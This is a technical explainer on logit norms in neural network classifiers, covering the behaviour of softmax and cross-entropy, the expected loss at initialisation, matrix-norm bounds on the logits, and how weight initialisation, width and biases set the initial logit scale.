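# Logit norms in neural networks: how initialisation, width and normalisation set them, and what they do to learning

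## What logit norm is, and how softmax and cross-entropy respond to it

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logit norm measures how large these scores are. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights to make those probabilities fit the right answers. The probabilities depend on the size of the logits as well as their order. Very small logits give every class nearly the same probability, while very large ones put almost all of it on a single class. The network's random starting weights already produce logits before training, and the norm of these initial logits affects both the first phase of training and the kind of network it produces.

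### From the last hidden layer to a probability

In a classifier with $C$ classes, the hidden layers turn an input, such as an image, into a vector $h$ of $m$ numbers, where $m$ is the width of the last hidden layer. A final weight matrix, the readout $W$, has $C$ rows and $m$ columns and maps $h$ to the logits, $z = Wh$. A language model has the same structure, and its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words and word fragments. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 50,257 of them.

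Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training then needs a number for how wrong these probabilities are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single example is $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Putting the softmax formula into it gives

$$L = -z_y + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

the negative of the correct logit plus a term known as log-sum-exp. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook, explains why software libraries like this form: logits have no upper limit, exponentials of them can overflow, and a numerically stable routine therefore works from the logits and not from finished probabilities.

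The softmax temperature $T$ is a positive number that divides every logit before the exponentials. The name comes from physics. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) treat each class as a state whose energy is its negative logit, which makes softmax the Boltzmann distribution over those states. They trace the use of temperature to a 1958 test by the statistician David Cox of whether a binary classifier's probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. Most people encounter temperature after training, when it is used to correct overconfidence or to control how random a chatbot's text is. This section is concerned with temperature applied during training.

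### Three quantities with one name

Papers use "logit norm" for different things, and the numbers are not comparable until one converts them.

Logit norm can mean the length of a single example's logit vector, $\|z\| = \sqrt{z_1^2 + \dots + z_C^2}$. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) uses this definition and proposes LogitNorm, a training method that holds the length constant.

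Logit norm can also mean the Frobenius norm of the logits matrix for a whole dataset, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $M$, the $C \times N$ matrix of logit vectors for $N$ examples. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) uses this norm over the training set, as does *Unpacking Softmax* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2025), which has the most direct evidence on how logit size affects image classifiers.

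The logit standard deviation, $s$, is the typical size of one logit. It is the natural quantity for theory, since it does not grow merely because there are more classes or more examples. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) makes the conversion in passing, dividing the length of the logit vector by the square root of the vocabulary size. In general, for logits that average zero,

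$$\|z\| \approx s\sqrt{C}, \qquad \|M\|_F \approx s\sqrt{CN}.$$

With $s = 1$, one example's logit vector has length about 3.2 for 10 classes, 10 for 100 classes and 224 for GPT-2's vocabulary. Over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the Frobenius norm of the logits is about 707. Confusing the two norms can lead to large errors. A Frobenius norm of 100 over that training set means $s \approx 0.14$, and every class gets close to a tenth of the probability. A length of 100 for a single ten-class example means $s \approx 32$, and one class gets nearly all the probability.

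### What softmax ignores

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^c$. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits, and *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives the relation as $z_i - z_j = \ln(p_i/p_j)$. A difference of 2.3 makes one class about ten times as probable as another, and a difference of 4.6 makes it about a hundred times as probable.

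A logit norm can therefore be large even when the prediction is uniform. For example, ten logits that all equal 100 have a norm of 316. Subtracting the average logit from each one before measuring the norm removes the common part, which softmax ignores. For an untrained network with independent logits the correction is small, because the common part accounts for only $1/C$ of the expected squared norm, which is a tenth for ten classes and almost nothing for a vocabulary. It could matter more in a trained network, where nothing guarantees that the logits average zero. A common shift cancels only if it is still equal across the logits when it reaches the softmax. Dividing by a temperature keeps it equal, but *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) points out that a tanh cap, which squashes large logits, does not.

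Softmax at temperature $T$ on logits $z$ is ordinary softmax on $z/T$, so logits of length 300 at $T = 100$ give the same probabilities as logits of length 3 in the same direction at $T = 1$. Masarczyk and colleagues also factor the length out of the logit vector, which leaves a unit vector at temperature $T/\|z\|$. The probabilities therefore depend only on the logits' direction and on $T/\|z\|$, so a network with small logits behaves, at that moment, like one with a high temperature.

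Neither change alters the order of the classes, so accuracy does not change. The distribution approaches uniform as the temperature goes to infinity. As the temperature goes to zero, it collapses onto the top class, provided that class is strictly ahead. Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising a classifier's temperature never lowers the entropy of its prediction.

### The gradient with respect to the logits

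Training works backwards from the loss, and its first step is the derivative of $L$ with respect to each logit. In the two-term formula above, $-z_y$ contributes $-1$ for the correct class and nothing for the others. The log-sum-exp term contributes $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_k$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k,$$

where $q$ is the one-hot target, a vector with 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) proves the same formula for any target distribution $q$, one-hot or not.

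The components of this gradient always sum to zero, which is another form of the shift rule. Its length cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, however large the logits are. It approaches that limit when the network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong class, and it approaches zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class. When the probabilities are uniform, the correct class has gradient $-(1 - 1/C)$ and each of the others has $1/C$, so the squares add up to $1 - 1/C$. A temperature $T$ changes the gradient's length because the chain rule multiplies $p - q$ by $1/T$. This is why a high temperature and a small readout train differently even when they start from identical probabilities.

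There is a second derivative worth having, the one with respect to overall size. Multiply all the logits by a number $\beta$ and ask how the loss responds near $\beta = 1$. The answer is

$$\frac{dL}{d\beta} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y,$$

the average logit, weighted by the network's own probabilities, minus the correct logit. If the correct logit is the largest, this is negative, and growing the logits always lowers the loss, with no point at which to stop. Cross-entropy therefore keeps pushing the norm upwards on examples the network already gets right. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* blames this push for overconfidence, and its remedy, which *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) writes out, is to train on $z/(\tau\|z\|)$, with $\tau$ a fixed temperature, so that growth in length gains nothing.

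For an untrained network the sign is usually reversed. The correct logit is arbitrary and averages zero, while the weighted average is positive because it gives more weight to large logits, so larger random logits mean a higher loss.

### The loss before any learning

When all logits are at or near zero, every class has probability of about $1/C$ and the loss is about $\ln C$, which is 2.30 for 10 classes, 4.61 for 100, and 10.82 for a vocabulary of 50,257. *Unpacking Softmax* gives this loss as $\ln(1/n)$ for $n$ classes, which has the wrong sign. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) uses the dependence on $C$ to show that loss per token cannot fairly compare language models with different vocabularies, because if two models have learned nothing, the one with the smaller vocabulary has the lower loss.

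Agarwala and colleagues describe the two ends, near-uniform probabilities for small logits and near-certainty for large ones, and call the statistics in between intractable. For the average loss, though, a short calculation covers a good part of the middle. Suppose the logits are independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and suppose the correct label has nothing to do with the random weights. In $L = -z_y + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$ the first term then averages zero. The mean of $e^z$ for such a variable is $e^{s^2/2}$, so with many classes the sum is close to $C e^{s^2/2}$. Taking the logarithm,

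$$L \approx \ln C + \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

Schaeffer and Koyejo derive this for a language model whose readout weights are random and not shared with the input embedding. They simulated normally distributed logits for 32,768 classes, and the excess matched $s^2/2$ to within 0.2 per cent at five values of $s^2$ up to 2.

For independent normal logits, the approximation $s^2/2$ is an upper bound on the expected excess, because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. If the logits share a common component, softmax cancels that part of their spread, which reduces the excess further.

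The formula breaks down badly once $s$ is too large for the number of classes. The mean of $e^z$ comes mostly from rare draws about $s$ standard deviations above zero, but the largest of $C$ draws is typically no more than about $\sqrt{2\ln C}$ standard deviations above zero. When $s$ exceeds that, the draws the formula depends on are typically missing. Physicists know this problem as the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida solved in 1981. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) identifies softmax over independent normal logits with this model, and *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (2026) restates the limits for very many terms. In the terms used here, the excess is $s^2/2$ for $s$ below $\sqrt{2\ln C}$ and $s\sqrt{2\ln C} - \ln C$ above it. In the second case, the whole loss is $s\sqrt{2\ln C}$, which is roughly the size of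 the largest logit and grows linearly with $s$.

| Classes $C$ | $\ln C$ | Threshold $\sqrt{2\ln C}$ | $\ln C + s^2/2$ at $s=1$ | $\ln C + s^2/2$ at $s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 2.80 | 6.80 (too high) |
| 100 | 4.61 | 3.03 | 5.11 | 9.11 (too high) |
| 50,257 | 10.82 | 4.65 | 11.32 | 15.32 |

At $s = 1$ the excess is half a nat (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), and a little less for ten classes. At $s = 3$ the formula gives 4.5 nats, which is roughly right for the large vocabulary. The loss there is 15.32, the same as guessing uniformly among 4.5 million tokens, so the untrained network does far worse than uniform guessing over its own vocabulary. For ten classes the formula fails at $s = 3$, and the large-$C$ limit of 6.4 is also inaccurate because ten classes are too few. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, which puts the largest logit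 near 4.6 and the loss at about 5.

Softmax probabilities become concentrated gradually as the spread of the logits grows. *Attention over noisy examples* (2026) studied this change for the softmax inside attention, where the scores weight stored examples instead of classes. The weights began to concentrate at a score spread of about 1, where they still rested on the equivalent of three to six examples, for sets of 16 to 256. That number fell to about two only when the spread was twice as large. A spread of 1 is therefore a reasonable marker for where softmax starts to turn random logits into concentrated probabilities.

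### Singular values, rank, and what sets the starting norm

A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of that ellipsoid's half-axes. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which equals the number of linearly independent columns.

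Computed singular values are rarely exactly zero, so in practice people use the numerical rank, which is the number of singular values above a small threshold. A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.001 has rank 3, a numerical rank of 2 at a threshold of 0.01, and a Frobenius norm of 10.05, nearly all of it from one direction. Scaling a matrix up multiplies all its singular values by the same factor but doesn't change its rank. Masarczyk and colleagues link a low initial logit norm to rank-deficit bias, in which the final logits have a much lower rank than the number of classes. Because norm and rank are separate properties of the logits matrix, this link doesn't follow from their definitions.

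The same work identifies three design choices that set the initial logit norm at a fixed temperature: the scale of the random initial weights, the widths of the layers, and the presence and position of normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network. Each affects the logits $z = Wh$ by changing the size of the readout $W$, the hidden vector $h$, or both.

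## Matrix-norm bounds on the logits, and how tight they are

For one example the logits are $z = Wh$. Setting the hidden vectors of all $N$ examples side by side as columns gives an $m \times N$ matrix $A$, and the logits of the whole dataset are then

$$M = WA.$$

Several matrix inequalities bound the norm of such a product in terms of the norms of its factors. These bounds are easy to compute, and papers use them to explain how design choices affect the initial logits. For freshly initialised weights, they can be far above the actual norm. In the worked example below, the most familiar bound is 45 times the typical norm.

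### The Frobenius and spectral bounds

The logit for class $k$ on example $i$ is the inner product of row $k$ of the readout, $r_k$, with the hidden vector $h_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most $\|r_k\|^2\|h_i\|^2$. Summing over all classes and examples gives

$$\|M\|_F^2 \le \sum_k \|r_k\|^2 \sum_i \|h_i\|^2 = \|W\|_F^2\,\|A\|_F^2,$$

so $\|WA\|_F \le \|W\|_F\|A\|_F$.

Masarczyk and colleagues start from this bound when they explain why the initial scale matters. Suppose the readout's entries are independent normal draws with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. There are $Cm$ of them, each with an expected square of $\sigma^2$, so $\|W\|_F \approx \sigma\sqrt{Cm}$ and the bound becomes

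$$\|M\|_F \lesssim \sigma\sqrt{Cm}\,\|A\|_F.$$

The step from $\|W\|_F$ to $\sigma\sqrt{Cm}$ is very accurate. With 10 classes and a width of 2048, the readout has 20,480 entries, and its Frobenius norm varies by only about half a per cent between random draws. Nearly all the slack comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is exact only for parallel vectors. The bound is therefore exact only if all the rows of $W$ and all the columns of $A$ lie along a single line. The logit vectors would then all be multiples of one another, unlike those a random readout produces.

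The spectral norm, written $\|W\|_2$, gives a sharper bound. By definition, $\|Wh_i\| \le \|W\|_2\|h_i\|$ for every example. Squaring and summing over the examples gives

$$\|WA\|_F \le \|W\|_2\,\|A\|_F.$$

The spectral-norm bound is never looser than the Frobenius bound, because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its Frobenius norm. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives Gordon's theorem that the expected spectral norm of a $C \times m$ matrix of standard normal entries is at most $\sqrt C + \sqrt m$. This limit is nearly exact for large matrices, so a random readout has $\|W\|_2 \approx \sigma(\sqrt C + \sqrt m)$. The paper also includes the Bai–Yin law, which gives the same value for large matrices under any entry distribution with a finite fourth moment, including the uniform distribution.

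### The exact value for random weights

For random weights there is no need for a bound, because the expected squared norm has an exact formula. Write one logit as $M_{ki} = \sum_j W_{kj}A_{ji}$ and square it. The result contains a term $W_{kj}W_{kl}A_{ji}A_{li}$ for every pair of hidden units $j$ and $l$. When $j \ne l$ the two weights are independent with mean zero, so the term averages to nothing. When $j = l$ it averages to $\sigma^2A_{ji}^2$. The expected square of the logit is therefore $\sigma^2\|h_i\|^2$, and adding up over $C$ classes and $N$ examples gives

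$$\mathbb{E}\,\|WA\|_F^2 = C\sigma^2\,\|A\|_F^2.$$

*Finding structure with randomness* (2009), a paper on randomised matrix algorithms, gives the same identity in a more general form, with a fixed matrix on each side of the random one. The derivation needs the readout to be independent of $A$ and its entries to be independent of each other, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, but the entries need not be normally distributed. In an untrained network the readout is normally independent of $A$, because $A$ depends only on the data and on the earlier layers, whose weights are separate random draws, but this independence ends with the first training update.

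Taking the square root of the formula gives a typical norm of $\sigma\sqrt C\,\|A\|_F$. The Frobenius estimate is $\sqrt m$ times larger. The numbers below, in units of $\sigma\|A\|_F$, are for the network in several of Masarczyk and colleagues' experiments (10 classes, width 2048) and for a readout with GPT-2's vocabulary and a width of 768.

| | Formula | $C=10$, $m=2048$ | $C=50{,}257$, $m=768$ |
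|---|---|---|---|
| Typical norm, random readout | $\sqrt C$ | 3.16 | 224 |
| Spectral bound | $\sqrt C+\sqrt m$ | 48.4 | 252 |
| Frobenius bound | $\sqrt{Cm}$ | 143 | 6,213 |

The spectral bound is too large by a factor of $1+\sqrt{m/C}$. This factor is 15 for the image classifier, which has far fewer classes than hidden units, and 1.12 for the large-vocabulary model.

The singular values show why the two cases differ. The lower half of Gordon's theorem puts the smallest singular value of the ten-class readout at about $\sigma(\sqrt m - \sqrt C)$, so all ten lie between roughly $42\sigma$ and $48\sigma$. The readout therefore stretches ten directions of the hidden space by nearly the same factor, about $45\sigma$, and sends the other 2,038 to zero. A hidden vector independent of $W$ has on average only $10/2048$ of its squared length in those ten directions. The square root of that share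 is about 0.07, and multiplying it by 45 gives the 3.16 in the table. A readout with more classes than hidden units sends no direction to zero, so it stretches a typical vector by almost the largest possible factor.

The length of the logit vector for a single ten-class example varies between draws, with a mean of about 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7 in units of $\sigma\|h\|$, so a length near 48 would practically never occur.

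Dividing the typical norm by $\sqrt{CN}$ turns it into the logit standard deviation of the previous section:

$$s \approx \sigma \cdot \frac{\|A\|_F}{\sqrt N},$$

which is $\sigma$ times the root-mean-square length of a hidden vector. Neither the number of classes nor the width appears in it. Mistaking the bound for the value has visible consequences. For a ten-class network whose true $s$ is 1, the Frobenius estimate would put $s$ at 45, which implies a starting loss of about 70 instead of just under 2.8.

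Doubling the width while holding $\sigma$ and $\|A\|_F$ fixed raises the Frobenius estimate by 41 per cent but leaves the typical logit norm unchanged. The $\sqrt m$ in the bound is therefore not evidence that random logits grow as $\sqrt m$. Width can still change the initial logits through the norm of $A$, which sums the activity of more units, and through $\sigma$, which common initialisation schemes tie to the layer widths. The estimate does scale correctly with the readout's $\sigma$, because the bound and the typical norm are both proportional to it.

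### The product over many layers

The same reasoning extends from the readout to the whole network. The ReLU activation replaces negative numbers by zero, so it can never make a vector longer. In a network without bias terms, each hidden layer with weights $W_\ell$ therefore satisfies $\|\mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell x)\| \le \|W_\ell\|_2\|x\|$, and chaining $D$ hidden layers and the readout gives

$$\|z\| \le \|W\|_2\,\|W_D\|_2 \cdots \|W_1\|_2\,\|x\|.$$

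The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives this product as a bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, the most the output can change per unit of change in the input. In a network without biases, a zero input produces zero logits, so the Lipschitz constant also limits the length of the logit vector.

He initialisation, common in ReLU networks, gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the layer's fan-in. For a square layer of width $m$, this makes $\sigma = \sqrt{2/m}$ and the spectral norm about $\sigma \cdot 2\sqrt m = 2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ at any large width. For eight such layers, the product of the spectral norms is about $(2\sqrt2)^8 = 4096$. Frobenius norms give a much looser bound. At width 2048, each layer has a Frobenius norm of about 64, and the product over eight layers is $64^8 \approx 3 \times 10^{14}$.

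The typical gain of the eight layers is about 1. For a fixed input $x$, each entry of $W_\ell x$ is normal with mean zero and variance $2\|x\|^2/m$. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, which halves the expected square to $\|x\|^2/m$, so the expected sum of squares over $m$ units is $\|x\|^2$. At width 2048, random variation in the weights changes the length by only about 7 per cent after eight layers.

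The bound is too large by a factor of 2.83 per layer for two reasons. First, it leaves out the effect of ReLU, which removes half of the squared length and so accounts for a factor of $\sqrt2$. Second, it uses the layer's largest stretch over all input directions, which for a square random matrix is twice the typical stretch. This accounts for the remaining factor of 2.

An input is very unlikely to be stretched by the full norm of every layer. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains that the product of the layers' norms is an overestimate because each norm is determined by a single direction of greatest expansion. To reach the product, a vector leaving one layer along its most stretched output direction would have to enter the next layer along that layer's most stretched input direction. For independent random layers of width 2048, the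 cosine between two such directions is typically about 0.02.

Even for the worst possible input, the gain is much less than 4096. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that the hidden layers of a random ReLU network without biases have a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number, whatever the depth, if the network is wide enough. An earlier bound cited in the paper grows as $2^D$ for $D$ hidden layers, which is 256 for eight. For a complete network with $d$ inputs and one output, the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{d\ln(eD)}$, up to a constant factor in either direction. These results use a variant of He initialisation. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) gives the conversion to the usual scheme, which is to divide by $\sqrt d$. The estimate then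 becomes $\sqrt{\ln(eD)}$, which is 1 for one hidden layer, 1.75 for eight and 2.4 for a hundred.

These theorems require enormous widths. The second needs a width of order $dD^6\ln(eD)$, which is billions of units for eight layers and a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 numbers. The results describe a limit that no practical network reaches, but the argument about mismatched directions does not depend on reaching that limit.

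Measurements on real architectures are consistent with this. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports a product bound of about $10^{27}$ for an untrained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier.

### Alignment, and what training does to the bounds

The singular value decomposition shows how far a given product falls below its bounds. It factors each matrix into a rotation, a diagonal matrix of singular values and another rotation: $W = U_W\Sigma_WV_W^\top$ and $A = U_A\Sigma_AV_A^\top$. Rotations do not change the Frobenius norm, so the outer two drop out and leave

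$$\|WA\|_F = \|\Sigma_W\,Q\,\Sigma_A\|_F, \qquad Q = V_W^\top U_A.$$

The columns of $V_W$ are the hidden directions that the readout responds to, and the columns of $U_A$ are the directions that the data's hidden vectors occupy. The entries of $Q$ are the cosines between them. If $W$ has singular values $\omega_1 \ge \omega_2 \ge \dots$ and $A$ has $\alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots$, then

$$\|WA\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} \omega_i^2\,Q_{ij}^2\,\alpha_j^2.$$

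The squared cosines in any row or column of $Q$ add up to 1, so they act as weights that decide which $\omega$ multiplies which $\alpha$. The sum is largest when the strongest readout direction coincides with the strongest activation direction, the second with the second, and so on. This gives the bound

$$\|WA\|_F \le \|\Sigma_W\Sigma_A\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \omega_i^2\alpha_i^2},$$

which Masarczyk and colleagues use to analyse how logits grow. It is a case of von Neumann's trace inequality, applied to $W^\top W$ and $AA^\top$. As *On convexification/optimization of functionals including an l2-misfit term* (2016) explains, equality holds exactly when the two matrices can share their singular vectors. Alignment is the degree to which the singular vectors of $W$ and $A$ match in this way.

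A random readout has no preferred orientation, so each $Q_{ij}^2$ averages $1/m$. Substituting that value gives an expected squared norm of $\|W\|_F^2\|A\|_F^2/m$, which is again the exact result. The Frobenius estimate is therefore too large by a factor of $\sqrt m$ because it assumes perfect alignment and a single dominant direction, when the average squared cosine is 1/2048.

The norm of a product depends on how the two matrices are oriented relative to each other. Suppose two 2×2 matrices each have singular values 10 and 1. If their strong directions line up, the product has singular values 100 and 1 and a Frobenius norm of about 100. If the strong direction of each lines up with the weak direction of the other, both singular values are 10 and the norm is about 14. Rotating one matrix can therefore change the norm of the product sevenfold without changing the size of either matrix, and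 the larger norm comes with less even singular values.

For a random ten-class readout, the singular-value bound depends on how the activations are spread across directions. If they spread evenly over all 2048 directions, the bound is 3.16, the same as the typical norm. If they all lie along one direction, it is about 48, the same as the spectral bound. ReLU activations are closer to the second case, because they are never negative and so share a common direction. For units whose inputs are normally distributed around zero, the squared mean activation is $1/\pi$, or about 32 per cent, of the mean square, so the bound is at least 27, more than eight times the typical norm.

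Training can close this gap quickly. For one example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the readout is $(p-q)h^\top$, so one step of gradient descent changes $W$ by a multiple of this matrix, whose rows are all parallel to $h$. On the same example, the update meets the Frobenius bound with equality, whereas the random weights fall short of it by a factor of $\sqrt m$. At width 2048, an update with 2.2 per cent of the readout's Frobenius norm therefore moves that example's logits by as much as the random readout contributes.

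Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, measure alignment with the ratio $\|Wx\|/(\|W\|_2\|x\|)$, the fraction of the spectral bound that a vector attains. This ratio is about 0.065 for the random ten-class readout. They found that in transformers the ratio for accumulated weight updates hardly depended on width.

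Theory for deep linear networks, which have no activation function, shows that alignment spreads to every layer. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyses cross-entropy training in the limit of infinitely small steps. The difference $W_\ell^\top W_\ell - W_{\ell-1}W_{\ell-1}^\top$ between neighbouring layers stays constant while the weights grow without limit, so it vanishes relative to the weights and the layers align. Weight decay has a similar effect under squared-error loss. *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) builds on a result that neighbouring layers have the same singular values at every minimum, and that their singular vectors align when those values are distinct.

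Once the layers align, the remaining slack in the Frobenius bound depends on rank. Take $D$ aligned matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 1 and $r$ equal singular values of $1/\sqrt r$. Their product has a Frobenius norm of $r^{-(D-1)/2}$, which reaches the bound of 1 only when $r = 1$. With ten classes and nine matrices, the norm is $1/6561$ at rank 9 and $1/16$ at rank 2, about 410 times as large. Garrod and colleagues conclude that depth favours low rank because multiplying low-rank matrices preserves more of their norm.

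Nonlinear networks behave this way only in part. Masarczyk and colleagues saw alignment form early in networks trained at high temperature and hardly at all in their baselines. For fully connected ReLU networks on a small benchmark, Khromov and Singh compared the product of spectral norms, which bounds the network's sensitivity to its input, with the largest sensitivity they found on the training data. In a network 65,536 units wide, the sensitivity grew 40-fold during training and the bound only 10-fold, so the bound became four times tighter. At a width of 256, the sensitivity grew 63-fold and the bound 66-fold, so the bound stayed about as loose as before.

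For ResNet-50, the gap reached about 40 orders of magnitude during training. The bounds on the single product $WA$ can thus describe a trained network much better than a newly initialised one. The product over all layers may still be useless as an estimate, because it requires a match at every layer and the shortfalls multiply across layers.

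## How the initial scale of the hidden layers reaches the logits

In an untrained network, the logit standard deviation $s$ is the readout's $\sigma$ times the root-mean-square length of the last hidden vector. Without normalisation layers, each hidden layer multiplies the size of the signal by a factor set by its initial weights, so the length of the last hidden vector depends on the product of these factors.

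### The recursion for ReLU layers

Hidden layer $\ell$ takes a vector $h_{\ell-1}$ with $m_{\ell-1}$ entries, computes the weighted sums $g = W_\ell h_{\ell-1}$ and applies ReLU to each one to get $h_\ell$. Suppose the weights are drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero and has standard deviation $\sigma_\ell$. Let $q_\ell = \|h_\ell\|^2/m_\ell$ be the mean squared activation.

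The cross terms average to nothing, as they did for the readout, so each weighted sum has an expected square of $\sigma_\ell^2\|h_{\ell-1}\|^2 = m_{\ell-1}\sigma_\ell^2\,q_{\ell-1}$. ReLU again removes exactly half of the expected square, because $g$ and $-g$ are equally likely:

$$\mathbb{E}\,q_\ell = \frac{m_{\ell-1}\,\sigma_\ell^2}{2}\;q_{\ell-1}.$$

Each layer multiplies the expected mean squared activation by its fan-in, $m_{\ell-1}$, times $\sigma^2/2$. This holds for any fixed input because the expectation is only over the weights. After $D$ layers, the expected mean squared activation $q_D$ is $q_0$, the mean square of the input's entries, times the product of all $D$ factors. No ReLU follows the readout, so its factor is not halved and $s^2 = m\,\sigma_{\text{out}}^2\,q_D$, where $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ is the readout's scale.

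### He, Glorot and PyTorch's default

With He's variance of $2/\text{fan-in}$ the factor is 1. Software libraries often call this scheme Kaiming initialisation.

According to *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), Glorot and Bengio derived their initialisation for networks with tanh activations. Near zero, tanh is almost the identity, so it barely changes the signal's size, and the forward pass needs $\text{fan-in}\cdot\sigma^2 = 1$ to preserve that size. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by $W^\top$, so each entry of the new gradient is a sum over the layer's outputs, and preserving the gradient's size needs $\text{fan-out}\cdot\sigma^2 = 1$. Both conditions can hold only when fan-in equals fan-out, so Glorot's rule is a compromise, $\sigma^2 = 2/(\text{fan-in}+\text{fan-out})$. With this variance, a square ReLU layer halves the mean squared activation.

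By default, PyTorch draws the weights of a linear layer uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{\text{fan-in}}$ and $1/\sqrt{\text{fan-in}}$. A uniform distribution between $-a$ and $a$ has variance $a^2/3$, so the weights have variance $1/(3\cdot\text{fan-in})$, which is a sixth of He's value. Each ReLU layer therefore multiplies the mean squared activation by $1/6$.

### A worked example with eight hidden layers

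A CIFAR-10 classifier with 3072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 2048 ReLU units, ten classes and no biases has nine weight matrices. Eight of them, including the readout, follow a ReLU and have a fan-in of 2048. Each of these eight multiplies the expected square of the weighted sums by $2048\,\sigma^2/2$, so together they change the typical size of a weighted sum by the square root of the product of the eight factors.

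| Initialisation | Factor per matrix (mean square) | Change in typical size over eight matrices | Logit standard deviation $s$ | Frobenius norm, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 1 | none | 1.41 | 1,000 |
| Glorot | 1/2 (readout: about 1) | 1/11 | 0.097 | 68 |
| PyTorch default | 1/6 | 1/1,296 | 0.00045 | 0.32 |
| Normal, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 0.102 | 1/9,095 | 0.00006 | 0.04 |

The last two columns assume standardised images, whose entries have a mean square of 1, and they include the first matrix. Glorot's factor differs at the readout because a ten-class output layer has a fan-out of only 10. Under He initialisation, the initial logits are large enough that softmax gives some classes noticeably higher probabilities than others, while the other three rules give nearly uniform probabilities.

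Masarczyk and colleagues trained a network of this depth and width from He initialisation, PyTorch's default and normal draws with several values of $\sigma$. They describe the logit norm before training as proportional to $\sigma$. But if one $\sigma$ sets all nine matrices, the recursion implies that the logits scale with $\sigma^9$, so halving $\sigma$ divides them by 512. Their Frobenius bound looks linear in $\sigma$ because the other eight powers are inside $\|A\|$.

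### What random biases add

Many layers also add a bias, a number that does not depend on the input, to each weighted sum. If the biases are random with variance $\tau^2$, and $v_\ell$ is the expected square of a weighted sum in layer $\ell$, the recursion becomes

$$v_{\ell+1} = \tau^2 + \gamma\,v_\ell, \qquad \gamma = \frac{m\,\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Each layer multiplies the expected square by $\gamma$ and adds $\tau^2$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the image's contribution therefore shrinks toward zero with depth, and the expected square settles at $\tau^2/(1-\gamma)$.

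PyTorch draws the biases of a linear layer from the same range as its weights, so in the example $\tau^2 = 1/6144$ and $\gamma = 1/6$. This gives a floor of 0.014 for the logit standard deviation, about 31 times the 0.00045 that the image produces in a network without biases. The readout's biases account for five-sixths of the variance at this floor.

The floor is essentially the same for every input. In the deeper layers, the biases determine which units are active, so two different images produce almost identical hidden vectors. The Frobenius norm of the logits over the training images is then about 10, and nearly all of it comes from a single logit vector repeated 50,000 times. The measured norm can therefore be much larger than the part that depends on the image. Subtracting each class's average logit over the images removes the repeated part.

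At He's variance $\gamma$ is 1, so there is no decay and the bias terms accumulate. *How to Start Training* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2018) proves that activations then stay bounded as depth grows only if the sum of the bias variances is finite. With PyTorch's default biases, nine layers would add only about 0.0015 to a mean square of 2.

### Why depth magnifies small errors

Suppose every layer's $\sigma$ is $1+\varepsilon$ times He's value. Each layer then multiplies the signal's typical length by $1+\varepsilon$, and $D$ layers multiply it by $(1+\varepsilon)^D$, which is about $e^{\varepsilon D}$ for small $\varepsilon$. A $\sigma$ that is 5 per cent too large makes the signal about 1.5 times as long after eight layers and 131 times as long after a hundred. The tolerable error in $\sigma$ is therefore roughly proportional to $1/D$.

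Hanin and Rolnick found an error of this kind in the Keras library. In 2018 Keras truncated its "He normal" distribution at two standard deviations, which lowers the standard deviation of the weights by 12 per cent. Eight layers of such weights shrink the signal to 36 per cent of its length, and a hundred layers to about three millionths. Of Keras's standard initialisers, only He uniform had exactly the right variance for ReLU.

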